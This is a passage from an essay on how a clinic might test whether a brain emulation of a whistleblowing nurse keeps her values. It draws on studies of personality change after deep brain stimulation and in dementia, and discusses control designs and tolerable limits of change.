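Other studies found similar gaps. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* tested 40 patients before surgery and three months after stimulation began. Relatives reported that the patients had become less likely to think before acting. According to *Becoming more oneself?*, the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this but less persistent. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) questioned 17 patients and a close relative of each. Eight patients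 thought they had become more agreeable since the treatment, and seven relatives thought the patient had become less so. The study was very small and relied on people's memories, but it suggests that someone can sincerely report the opposite change from the one their family sees.

Merner and colleagues report more encouraging results. Ratings of the characteristics that patients most feared losing rose on average after surgery, and patients and their partners tended to see the same trend. Among 49 patients, 23 reported a clear increase in at least one characteristic and only 4 a clear decrease. Even those few decreases may have been noise, because "clear" meant a change of at least one standard deviation, which is below the threshold that the reliable change index would set. If each rating were as reliable as the average of three, noise alone would produce about six clear decreases among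 147 ratings, and the patients reported five.

The studies may differ partly because they measured different things. Questions about humour or kindness could miss a loss of forethought. Parkinson's disease also changes people, so some patients may have been recovering traits that the illness had suppressed. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes interviews in which some families said the treatment had restored the person they used to know. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list a lack of randomised trials among the field's main limitations. Without such trials, it is hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease or reduced medication.

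*Specificity of Cognitive and Behavioral Complaints in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that people with mild brain injuries complained of changes that their relatives didn't see. So the clinic should collect both the nurse's own account and the relatives' account, and investigate when they differ, without assuming that either is right.

### Why the emulation's own assurance is weak evidence

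The most natural check is to ask the emulated nurse whether she is still herself, but she would have to judge any change with the mind it had affected. She would still have her memories to consult, and people usually know their own values better than anyone else does.

Suppose the builder made the nurse's emulation more trusting but left her memories intact. She would remember reporting the hospital, the sleepless nights and the friends she lost. The real nurse thinks it was worth it, but the emulation might think she had been too hard on people who meant well. She could sincerely describe this as wisdom that came with a calmer life. Nothing in her memory would contradict her, because only the weight she gave to the facts would have changed.

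The brain surgery studies suggest that this can happen, at least on a small scale. Many of the patients remembered their earlier lives but didn't report changes that others saw. Dementia makes the problem worse. Strohminger and Nichols asked relatives instead of patients partly because people with dementia are often unaware of their illness and their failing memory makes it harder to compare themselves with who they used to be.

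An emulation's satisfaction also depends on what the person believed before. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. Sixteen held or leaned towards the view that being emulated would count as being revived. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would, by definition, stay enthusiastic. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn what it was running on. Neither reaction would therefore be more than slight evidence of whether the copy was good. If the emulation of a lifelong sceptic woke up perfectly content, that would be a reason to examine it more closely.

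The nurse could record her own judgments before the scan, which would be better evidence of her values than her emulation's account of them. She could describe which changes she would accept and which she would regard as losing herself. She could also explain, case by case, why she would or wouldn't sign a document or report a colleague. People who knew her could then compare her reasons with the emulation's. An altered emulation might still judge a well-known case from her past correctly, but find it harder to judge a new case as she would have.

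A person's present wishes shouldn't always overrule those of her emulation. People sometimes change their values for good reasons and are glad they did, and an emulation is entitled to do the same. But an emulation can't tell by introspection whether it reached a new view by thinking or its builder put it there.

### Losing a body and learning that one is a copy

Even a perfect emulation would probably score differently from the nurse, because it would have lost its body and learned that it was a copy. Testing straight after the upload, as Linssen and Koene suggest, might not avoid this, because the news alone might make a wary person warier within minutes.

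The most direct control would be to run the emulation alongside the living original and give both the same tests on the same days for a year. If their scores drifted apart, the clinic could compare the gap with how much the original's own scores normally vary, and it could collect as much baseline data from her as it liked. It would still have to allow for the effects of the emulation's loss of a body, and for the possibility that knowing she had a copy might change the original too.

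This would require a way to scan the synapses of a brain without destroying the brain, and no such method exists. After a destructive scan, only indirect controls are possible, and nobody has tried any of them on an emulation.

The clinic could make the nurse's situation before the scan resemble the emulation's after it. It could hold her baseline sessions in virtual reality, each time after she had slept, and tell her that she might already be the emulation. If the virtual body was good enough, the emulation would take its first test in the same room and with the same doubt. The nurse would have to agree to this in advance, and the clinic could keep it up only briefly. It would also be odd to do this to someone whose main trait is distrust.

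The clinic could also assign patients at random to two builders. Both groups would lose their bodies and learn that they were copies, so if the first builder's emulations became 3 points more trusting and the second's didn't change, those experiences couldn't explain the difference. With 200 patients in each group, the comparison could detect a gap of about 1 point, but it would miss a shift that both builders caused.

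Existing illnesses also give a rough idea of how losing a body might change a person. Most ALS patients in Strohminger and Nichols's survey had lost much of their ability to move, yet their relatives still saw them as largely the same people. The comparison is imperfect, because an emulation's situation would be stranger and some people with ALS also develop mental symptoms. Still, if an emulated person became markedly less honest, the clinic shouldn't assume that the missing body was the cause.

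### How much change to accept

A clinic that rejected every emulation with a detectable change would require more stability than people have. People become more patient, lose their faith or develop a temper, and their families still treat them as the same people. Strohminger similarly says in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* that someone "can change quite a bit and still seem like basically the same ...", unless the change damages their moral faculties.

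Patients also accept some change in return for a benefit. In Levy and colleagues' study, all the patients and caregivers called the declines in thinking and speech tolerable, given how much the treatment had helped overall. Someone who would otherwise die might accept much more change.

The nurse could set her own limits before the scan. She might allow a large change in sociability, a moderate one in anxiety and almost none in honesty or in her willingness to report wrongdoing. The clinic would have to show that each change was within its limit, which takes more evidence than failing to find a change. If the limit for distrust was 5 points and the emulation's average score exactly matched hers, the clinic could not rule out a true change of up to 10.7 points with only one test before the scan and one after. It would need about five tests before and five after to be 95 percent confident that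 the true change was under 5 points, and more if the average scores differed.

Comparing uploading with ordinary life makes uploading seem less drastic than it is. People's values and personalities usually change slowly, through experiences they can remember and argue about, and their friends have time to object. An emulation's changes would happen all at once, and the builder would have chosen or allowed them.

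Ordinary changes also go in different directions in different people, whereas emulation could shift everyone the same way. A shift that is tolerable in one person can do damage when everyone shares it. Suppose only people at least two standard deviations above average in distrust would report a hospital that concealed its errors. That is about 2,300 people in a population of 100,000. If emulation made everyone 2 points more trusting on the earlier scale, about 1,400 would still report it, a drop of four in ten, even though each patient's change would be too small for a single test to detect.
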